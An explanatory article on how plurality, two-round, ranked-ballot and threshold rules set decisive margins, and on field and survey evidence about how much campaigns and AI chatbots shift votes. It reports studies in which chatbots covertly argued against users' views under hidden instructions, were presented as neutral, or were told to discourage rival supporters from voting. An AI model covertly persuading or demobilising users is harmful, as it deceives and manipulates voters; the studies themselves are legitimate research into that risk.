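# Why small AI persuasion effects matter more under some voting rules than others

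## Votes, margins and voting rules

A voting rule is the procedure that turns ballots into a winner or a set of seats, and it determines where in the count a few votes can change the outcome. In the first round of Peru's presidential election in April 2026, the last candidate to reach the runoff finished 21,210 votes, or 0.127 of a percentage point, ahead of the next candidate, according to Andina's *Peru's ONPE at 100%*. A shift of a tenth of a point from one to the other would have changed who advanced. In Ireland's presidential election of October 2025, Catherine Connolly took 63.4% of the valid vote and Heather Humphreys 29.5%, according to official figures from Ireland's Presidential Returning Officer (2026), so Connolly would still have won if several points had shifted to Humphreys.

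Experiments mostly find that political persuasion, by people or by AI systems, moves few votes in real campaigns. A few votes would have been enough to change the result in Peru but not in Ireland. Whether a small effect matters also depends on how far the result was from the nearest decisive cutoff, a point in the count where a few votes change the result. Examples include the line between first and second place and a legal minimum of 5% of the vote.

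### One electorate, four counts

Most national elections use one of a few voting rules. The *Electoral System Design Database*, kept by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, covers the legislatures of 217 countries and territories. It lists 84 with party-list proportional representation, 61 with plurality voting in single-member districts, 32 with mixed systems, 18 with a two-round system and 2 (Australia and Papua New Guinea) with ranked ballots in single-member districts. A few countries appear under more than one heading. Two-round systems are more common in presidential elections. Bormann and Golder's *Democratic Electoral Systems Around the World, 1946-2020* found that two-round majority rules governed 66% of democratic presidential elections in the 2010s, up from 6% in the 1950s.

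An invented electorate shows how these rules work. It has 1,000 voters and four parties, and every voter has a full ranking of them:

| Voters | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | Right | Centre | Farmers | Left |
| 240 | Left | Centre | Farmers | Right |
| 136 | Centre | Right | Farmers | Left |
| 100 | Centre | Left | Farmers | Right |
| 30 | Farmers | Centre | Left | Right |
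| 18 | Farmers | Left | Centre | Right |

Under plurality rule the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Only first choices count, so Right wins with 476 votes to Left's 240, Centre's 236 and the Farmers' 48. The decisive cutoff is between first and second place, where Right leads Left by 236 votes.

In a two-round system, a candidate needs a majority (501 votes here) to win in the first round. If nobody gets one, the leading candidates, usually two, meet in a second vote called the runoff. Some systems let more through. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, any candidate in French legislative elections with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered electors can advance. With the usual two places, Right and Left advance. If the same 1,000 people vote again and follow their rankings, Right picks up 136 Centre voters, Left gets everyone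 else, and Right wins 612 to 388. But Centre would have beaten Right 524 to 476 and missed the runoff by four votes, so the cutoff that matters is now second place rather than first.

Ranked ballots combine the rounds into one vote. Under the alternative vote, or instant-runoff voting, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and passes each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody has a majority. The Farmers are eliminated first, and 30 of their ballots pass to Centre and 18 to Left, which puts Centre on 266 and Left on 258. Left is eliminated next, all its ballots pass to Centre, and Centre wins 524 to 476. The winner is different even though no voter has changed their mind, and the decisive cutoff is now in the middle of the count, at the eight votes between Centre and Left. Similarly, in Ireland's 1990 presidential election, Brian Lenihan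 led Mary Robinson by 694,484 to 612,265 on first preferences, but Robinson won by 817,830 to 731,273 after the third candidate's ballots were transferred.

Proportional representation fills many seats together and shares them among parties roughly in line with their votes. Many such systems also have an electoral threshold, a minimum vote share that a party needs to receive seats. Suppose the 1,000 voters elect a council of 21 with a threshold of 5%, or 50 votes. The Farmers get no seats because they have only 48 votes. The D'Hondt formula, a common way to share out the seats, divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the 21 largest results. Right gets 11 seats, Left 5 and Centre 5, so Right can govern alone with 47.6% of the vote.

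If the Farmers win two more votes, their total of 50 clears the threshold and earns a seat, because 50 is larger than the 43.3 (476 divided by 11) that won Right its eleventh seat. Right drops to 10 of 21 seats and loses its majority. The ACE Project notes that D'Hondt tends to favour larger parties, but the result here does not depend on that formula, because the Sainte-Laguë formula, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, produces the same seats both times. A real party came this close in Germany's 2025 election, when the BSW, a new party, ended on 4.981% against a threshold of 5%, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025).

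### Margin

The margin is the distance, in votes or percentage points, between a result and the nearest decisive cutoff. Newspapers usually give the gap between the top two candidates, which is often the wrong distance. A more careful measure counts voters. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, use the standard definition from voting theory: the smallest number of voters whose preferences would have to change to alter the result. For the invented electorate the numbers are these:

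| Rule | Outcome | Nearest decisive cutoff | Fewest voters who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Right wins | First against second place | 119 (11.9%) |
| Two-round | Right wins | Second against third place in round one | 3 (0.3%) |
| Ranked ballot | Centre wins | Centre against Left, after the Farmers drop out | 5 (0.5%) |
| Proportional, 5% threshold | Right has a majority | The Farmers against the threshold | 2 (0.2%) |

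A voter who switches from the leader to a rival takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. This narrows the gap by two, so three switches are enough to overturn a lead of four. Each new supporter brings a party only one vote closer to a fixed threshold. Without the threshold, the proportional count would still have a cutoff for each seat that could go to a different party. Even with the Farmers excluded, 13 voters moving from Right to Left would give Left the last seat and end Right's majority.

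The table's numbers were chosen to sit near three of the cutoffs and far from the fourth, so it doesn't rank the rules. A different electorate could put plurality close to its cutoff. In Minnesota's first congressional district in November 2026, the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* had 322 votes between the top two candidates out of some 326,000, so 162 people voting the other way would have reversed the order. The invented electorate is also unusual because two-round and ranked-ballot counts of the same rankings rarely produce different winners. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that they agreed in 96% of the elections it examined, and that even plurality and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, agreed in 74%. Even when rules agree on the winner, the number of votes that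 would have to change to defeat that winner can differ greatly between them.

With ranked ballots, changing the winner can take fewer votes than the final-round lead suggests. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2011 election for the seat of Balmain in New South Wales, where the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round. Overturning that lead would have required changing 1,239 ballots. But the Greens had finished only 775 votes ahead of Labor one round earlier. Changing 388 ballots would have eliminated them in that round, and Labor would have inherited most of their advantage over the Liberals.

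In a parliamentary election, the margin that decides who governs is a sum of margins in individual seats. In the New South Wales election of 2015, the Liberal/National coalition led Labor by 46% to 34% of first preferences and won 54 of 93 seats. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) adds up the margins in the eight seats that the coalition won most narrowly and gets 10,398 votes out of 4.56 million, or 0.23%. Changing that many ballots in those seats would have left no side with a majority, but changing the same number spread evenly across the state would have had far less effect.

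### Net vote shift

The margin should be compared with the net vote shift, which is the change in a candidate's or party's share of the whole electorate's vote after allowing for how many people the message reached, how much of its effect faded before they voted, and how much of it opposing persuasion cancelled out. The net vote shift is nearly always much smaller than the persuasion effect, which is the average change in attitude or vote caused by a message or conversation, compared with not receiving it. Suppose a message reaches a tenth of the 1,000 voters and persuades 4% of them to switch from Left to Centre. If the effect doesn't fade and no opposing persuasion cancels it, four people switch, or 0.4% of the electorate. This changes the winner under the two-round rule, but under plurality Right still wins by 236 votes, with Centre instead of Left in second place.

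Percentages also need a stated base. Connolly's 63.4% was a share of valid votes. Turnout was below 50% and more than 200,000 people spoiled their ballots, so the same 914,143 votes came to 25% of registered electors. A campaign that reaches "10% of the electorate" may reach a much larger or smaller share of the people who vote.

### What experiments measure

Studies of persuasion report three kinds of outcome that are easy to confuse. The most common is a position on an attitude scale, often from 0 to 100. If a conversation raises the average rating of Centre by 3 points, the effect on votes depends on how that change is distributed. Everybody may have moved by 3 points, so that a Right supporter who used to rate Centre at 20 now rates it at 23 and votes as before. Or one person in ten may have moved by 30 points, and several of them may have changed sides.

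Stated vote is closer to actual voting. Researchers ask people whom they would vote for and report the change in percentage points, but people often answer minutes after reading the message, and some of them will not vote. Votes cast determine whether a cutoff is reached, but they are the hardest to study because the ballot is secret. Researchers have to compare official results between places that did and did not get the message, or ask people afterwards how they voted.

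The setting of an experiment matters as much as the outcome it measures. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, show the message to a randomly chosen group, and compare that group's answers with everyone else's. Nearly everyone in the treated group sees the message, so the design works well for measuring how a message can affect people who pay attention. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose whom to target in ordinary life. For example, a canvasser knocks on randomly chosen doors, and at many of them nobody answers. This gives a better idea of what a campaign would achieve, but usually with less precision about why.

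Studies often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it obscures the effect's size in percentage points of the vote, the unit that matters for elections. If answers on an attitude scale have a standard deviation of 25 scale points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 scale points. For a vote split evenly between two candidates, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points of the vote.

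A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance in how people were assigned to groups. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In a simple experiment on an evenly split vote, with 1,000 people in each of two groups, the interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to half a point either side would take roughly 77,000 people in each group, unless the researchers already knew enough about the participants to predict most of their votes. Half a point is five voters in the invented electorate, which is enough to change the outcome under three of the four rules, depending on which five they are. A result of "no significant effect" on the vote in an experiment of ordinary size can therefore be compatible with a shift that would decide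 a close election.

### How often a small shift could matter

Very close results are uncommon. In *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*, written for the US campaign group FairVote, Otis and Williams (2026) counted 37 full recounts and three reversed outcomes in 7,437 statewide general elections. But recounts are a poor measure of how often persuasion could change a result, because they exist to catch counting errors, which are tiny, and a race decided by half a point may not have one. Most of those contests also had a single cutoff, between first and second place. A two-round system adds another between second and third, and an electoral threshold adds one for every party that finishes near it.

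The voting rule alone doesn't determine the danger from a small persuasion effect. Peru and Portugal both chose their presidents in runoffs in 2026, but DW reported that Peru's ended at 50.135% to 49.865%, while Portugal's stood at 66.7% to 33.3% with 99% of ballots counted (Hairsine and Martin, 2026, *Portugal*). A comparison of rules has to combine where the cutoffs are, how close to them elections have finished, and what is won or lost when a result crosses one. It should show which rules turn the same small net vote shift into a different government, and how often.

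## How much persuasion moves votes

Much of what political scientists know about persuasion in real elections comes from American campaigns that let researchers choose at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Experiments with AI chatbots often report effects of ten points or more. Both results can be right, because most of the AI experiments measure effects on people who are already reading the argument.

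### Contact by campaigns

The 40 experiments covered letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television and online advertising. For contact within two months of election day, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman describe this as one voter persuaded in every 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. In the studies that compared official results between precincts, the average effect was −0.02 points.

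A shift of half a percentage point would have been more than enough to change who reached Peru's runoff. But where the data allowed, these figures describe effects on the people a campaign reached, so the net vote shift across a whole electorate would be smaller.

The older experiments gave their least precise estimates for personal conversation, which seemed the method most likely to change votes because it has the largest effects on turnout. Eight of them averaged −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. It enrolled voters in online surveys about many subjects, then sent canvassers to their doors with either a political script or a placebo. Afterwards it surveyed the people in both groups who had answered the door, which allowed a comparison between voters who had heard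 the message and similar voters who hadn't. In the experiments with results from the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction. With the older studies included, personal contact close to an election had an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

Bad canvassing doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016. Counter-campaigning doesn't explain it either, because opponents couldn't tell which voters were in which group and would have reached both alike. A better objection is that most of the experiments measured the effect of one extra contact. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small for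 an experiment to detect could still add up over a whole campaign. Their results also don't show what happens when a candidate changes position or gets better press coverage.

Contact long before election day changed how people said they would vote, but the change faded, and the same kind of contact close to the election had no clear effect. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for the four cases that Kalla and Broockman could follow over time. Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

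| Contest and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Their explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, most voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most choose based on the party label on the ballot.

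The other exception was a handful of campaigns that went to unusual lengths to find persuadable voters and faced an unusual opponent. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom didn't know that the Republican senator disagreed with them. The letters moved votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, a leaflet criticised the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well to it and white voters badly, so Working America took many white voters off its list. In the presidential race in Ohio, the organisation used an early experiment to choose whom to target, and its canvassing then gained 2.75 points among those voters.

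Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, but in a summary for campaigners they report that such targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford to run such experiments, and surveys can only identify the voters who answer them. Testing can also help campaigns choose their message as well as their audience. Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive they were.

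Persuasion works better where voters can't rely on party labels. In ballot measure campaigns, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, it was 4.5 points. The primary average is based on seven estimates, some very noisy, and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, although Kalla and Broockman describe both effects as clear. The Philadelphia result is additional evidence that primary voters can change their minds.

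Party loyalty may be only part of why general elections are different. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments run during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 participants and 291 messages. Messages changed people's votes more when they carried more information or concerned a candidate voters knew less about. Some people even deserted their own party. This suggests that campaigns fail partly because they repeat what voters already know.

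Later studies of advertising have also found little effect. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had gone to people who already supported the party running them. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump and found no average change in turnout after eight months. For television, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate that seeing 21 more Democratic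 than Republican advertisements raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, largely by changing who turned out.

Political advertising can be worth its price even when its effect on votes is too small for a study to detect. A Cato Institute brief on the Facebook and Instagram study gives an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television.

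### AI in survey experiments

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, and most of them ask about policies rather than candidates. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study of voters in three elections is an exception. In the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

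Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 scale points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. When a second model chose each reply based on how persuasive it predicted the reply would be, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 scale points to 9. With the most persuasive combination of methods, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 scale points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

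*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In text chats about policy, the debaters moved people by 8.3 scale points and AI moved them by 4.6 more. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and AI by 5.9 more. After the debaters had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

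The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to the canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The 2025 experiments had found more persistence, but after only a month, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

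Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Their two survey experiments had 19,145 participants and measured the share of people who supported a policy. A video of under a minute raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points. The minimum wage video failed to play, so the paper compared that result with an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study.

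A second round tested newer models, all released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but Claude ranked first and Grok generally ranked last in both rounds. The instruction to supply facts, which had worked well in the British experiments, made Claude and Grok more persuasive. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so what makes one model more persuasive may not work for another.

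In a survey, the short video advertisement changed the opinion of more than one person in eight, but in field experiments advertising has almost no detectable effect on votes. Part of the difference is that the survey measured opinions about a policy, while the field experiments measured choices between candidates. The setting also matters a great deal, which affects how to interpret all these numbers. AI's advantage over the video shows that AI is more persuasive with people who are paying attention, at least when it has several minutes to make its case.

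### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both kinds of effect in the same experiment. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 took part in the main experiment after four weeks of getting used to the chatbot.

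The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. From 5 August to 28 September 2026, the chatbot had a hidden instruction for 1,422 participants to argue briefly against the user's existing view, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used an ordinary version. In the final survey, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

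Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. To approximate a vote, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. Covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

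The 1-point figure is an average over everyone whose chatbot had the instruction, including the 40% who never encountered the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in the chatbot's daily news digest and added suggested topics to its home page, which nearly doubled the share. Even so, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. By a stricter count, fewer than half of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

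Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives 0.068 standard deviations for those it reached, which is less than a fifth of 0.36. The effect probably also faded before the final survey, which would explain some of the rest. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the users' own behaviour determined who was included.

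The covert conversations also contained much less about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Repeating the message didn't seem to help. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

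Some users noticed the covert persuasion. People with the covert version rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary chatbot did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. A company whose chatbot pushed harder would presumably lose more goodwill.

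### Why survey and field results differ

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to have a conversation that most of them would never have started. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, weeks before a national election. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and requests for advice on whom to vote for came up in about 0.01%.

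Surveys also tend to measure the effect before it can fade and before anyone else has answered the argument. The question is usually about a policy with no party label. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue that research likely overstates campaign effects when it isolates one element from the noise of real politics or studies voters before their party loyalties are fully active.

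The choice of participants may also matter. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. These conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters who later had an open conversation. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the larger effects are only weak evidence that people who answer surveys regularly are easier to persuade.

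There is no agreed rate for converting a survey effect into a campaign effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) based its rate on the guesses of 12 academics and campaign practitioners.

The field result also has problems, some of which could make the 1-point estimate too high. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas. Changing people's views of a well-known candidate would probably be harder. They paid participants to hold ten conversations a week and encouraged them to discuss economics. They also took the final measurement within days of the treatment ending and dropped a second one planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have lasted until an election.

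Other features of the study could make the estimate too low. The instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, although training a model to persuade can make it more effective. Participants had used the chatbot for just four weeks, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Most of them never used Claude Sonnet 5, the more persuasive of the two available models. A company could also have the chatbot draw on slanted sources, or raise the subject more often and accept the resulting complaints. If people begin to rely on chatbots for political advice, chatbots will have more chances to persuade them without having to raise the subject.

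Because of sampling error, the true effect could be smaller or larger than the estimate. The interval extends up to 3.7 points, which would be enough to decide many close elections if a large part of the electorate used the same chatbot and votes for candidates moved as easily as opinions on basic income. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

The experiment also tested only one way of using AI, in which a company quietly alters an assistant that people use for other things. A campaign that openly invites voters to chat doesn't need to wait for an opening or keep its argument short. It would probably reach fewer people, but each conversation would be more like the ones in the surveys. None of these AI experiments measured how such a campaign affects votes in an actual election.

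### Opinions and actions

How much an AI changes people's opinions may also be a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

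A modest relationship could have gone undetected because there were only eight or fifteen versions to compare, and in the second experiment their effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of each other. The difference in who responded is more informative for elections. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

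Signing a petition and going to vote both take some effort. Switching candidates takes no extra effort for someone who already plans to vote, so opinion may predict switching better than it predicts turnout. If the petition results carry over to voting, AI could add votes by getting a candidate's existing supporters to the polls, even where it persuades hardly anyone to switch. Each of those supporters would add one vote to the candidate's lead, while a voter who switches from the main rival would add two.

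## Why the same message moves more votes in some contests

A persuasive message changes a vote only if it closes the gap between a voter's ratings of two candidates. If a conversation raises everybody's rating of Centre by 4 scale points, it changes the votes only of people who had rated Centre less than 4 points below their favourite. Some contests have far more of these people than others.

Party labels help to explain why Kalla and Broockman found effects in American primaries and ballot measures but not in general elections. Labels may also matter less where there are many parties, because a voter may find two or three of the parties acceptable. If so, electoral institutions affect both how many votes a message changes and whether those votes change the result.

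### One experiment in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They recruited 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot, usually about the policy issue that mattered most to them. The researchers randomly chose which of the two leading candidates the chatbot would support. They told the American participants that the AI was neutral, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

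Before and after the conversation, participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the effects on stated vote, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contest | Candidate the chatbot supported | Effect compared with the rival's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Harris | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) |
| US president | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canadian parliament | Carney (Liberal) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
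| Canadian parliament | Poilievre (Conservative) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Polish president, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Polish president, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
| Polish president, runoff | Trzaskowski | 11.4 (6.5 to 16.2) |
| Polish president, runoff | Nawrocki | 13.3 (8.1 to 18.4) |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose chatbots had the standard instructions. The other chatbots had to avoid facts, though some in Poland instead could not tailor their arguments to the person or had no detailed guidance.

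All these figures compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. Some of Carney's 8.4 points are therefore votes that the pro-Poilievre chatbot took from him, and the effect compared with having no conversation would be smaller. None of the three experiments included a group that had no conversation, but comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives a rough estimate of that effect. Among people who talked to a candidate's chatbot, stated support for that candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, though some of those changes might have happened without the conversation.

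The American gains seem to have come partly from turnout. The chatbots changed preferences mainly among people who had opposed the candidate being promoted, but they also raised existing supporters' stated likelihood of voting. In Canada, the standard chatbots had no clear effect on supporters' likelihood of voting.

Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of the Americans again an average of 41 days later. About a third of the change in candidate preference remained. The two groups still differed by 3.0 points in stated votes for Harris (0.4 to 5.5) but no longer differed in stated votes for Trump (−2.6 to 2.6).

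### Why the American effect was smaller

The effects on first-round or parliamentary votes were about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States, and the effects on opinions differed by a similar factor. Participants placed themselves between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and the opposing chatbots left their two groups of participants 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because American opinions also moved less, a shortage of Americans close to switching their vote can't be the whole explanation. Strong party loyalty could explain both differences, but there are other possible explanations.

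In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. The American contest had two main parties, while the others had several. The American chatbots also had an extra instruction to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. A chatbot that tries to persuade a Harris supporter both to like Trump and to stay at home may do neither well. The researchers dropped that instruction for Canada and Poland, so the experiments can't separate its effect from those of the party system and the candidates' fame.

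The data count against several other explanations:

- **Subject.** About half the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, which persuaded them less than policy did. Among those who discussed policy the difference was still only about 3.8 scale points.
- **AI model.** The Canadian experiment also used models from DeepSeek and Meta, but OpenAI's model alone produced a difference of 11.0 scale points there.
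- **Trust in AI.** Canadians who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. But Canadian participants trusted it less on average than the Americans did (42 out of 100, compared with 54) and still changed their minds more.
- **Timing.** The American conversations took place at least two months before the election, when campaign contact had tended to work better in Kalla and Broockman's experiments. Timing should have made the American effect larger.

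Americans are also fairly easy to persuade on other subjects. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran another experiment, with 501 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among participants without strong views, support was 22.7 scale points higher (17.0 to 28.5) when the chatbot argued for the measure than when it argued against it. Strong opponents whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 14.8 scale points more supportive (6.0 to 23.7) than those whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. The experiment measured support rather than votes, but the results make national character an unlikely reason for the small effect in the presidential race.

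Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Voters usually know less about a ballot measure or a primary candidate than about a presidential nominee, so they also tend to have more to learn in contests without useful party labels. Broockman and Kalla's 2020 experiments found larger effects for the less familiar candidate within a single general election, where the party labels stayed the same. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that new information matters. When they told the chatbots not to use facts, the difference in opinion fell from 10.0 scale points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Voters who have already heard most of the facts should therefore be harder to persuade, whatever the party system.

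### Two questions about the Polish election

The Polish experiment allows a comparison of two contests with the same country, candidates, participants and timing. After a single conversation, people said how they would vote in the first round and in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, which Nawrocki later won narrowly. The effect for Trzaskowski was 9.5 points in the first round and 11.4 in the runoff. For Nawrocki, it rose from 6.3 points to 13.3.

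The likely reason is that supporters of eliminated candidates have to choose again. Someone who plans to vote for a third candidate may come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski during the conversation but still vote for the third candidate in the first round. In a runoff, that preference gives Nawrocki a vote. The regression estimates imply that, after their conversation, nearly half the Polish participants chose neither man for the first round, compared with about one in seven for the runoff.

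In the American experiment, about one in ten participants chose neither Harris nor Trump, which is close to the Polish figure for the runoff, yet the effects on votes were only a fraction of the size of those in Poland. So a contest between two candidates isn't necessarily hard to influence. The difficulty may depend on how many voters were strongly attached to one of the two before the campaign narrowed the field.

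This is suggestive evidence at best. Lin and colleagues describe the runoff analysis as exploratory, meaning not committed to in advance. The intervals for the two rounds overlap, almost completely in Trzaskowski's case. Because the same people answered both questions, a direct test of the difference would be more informative than comparing the intervals. The runoff was also hypothetical when respondents answered. Before a real runoff, voters see two more weeks of campaigning, and some hear their first-round candidate endorse a finalist.

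### Canvassing in France

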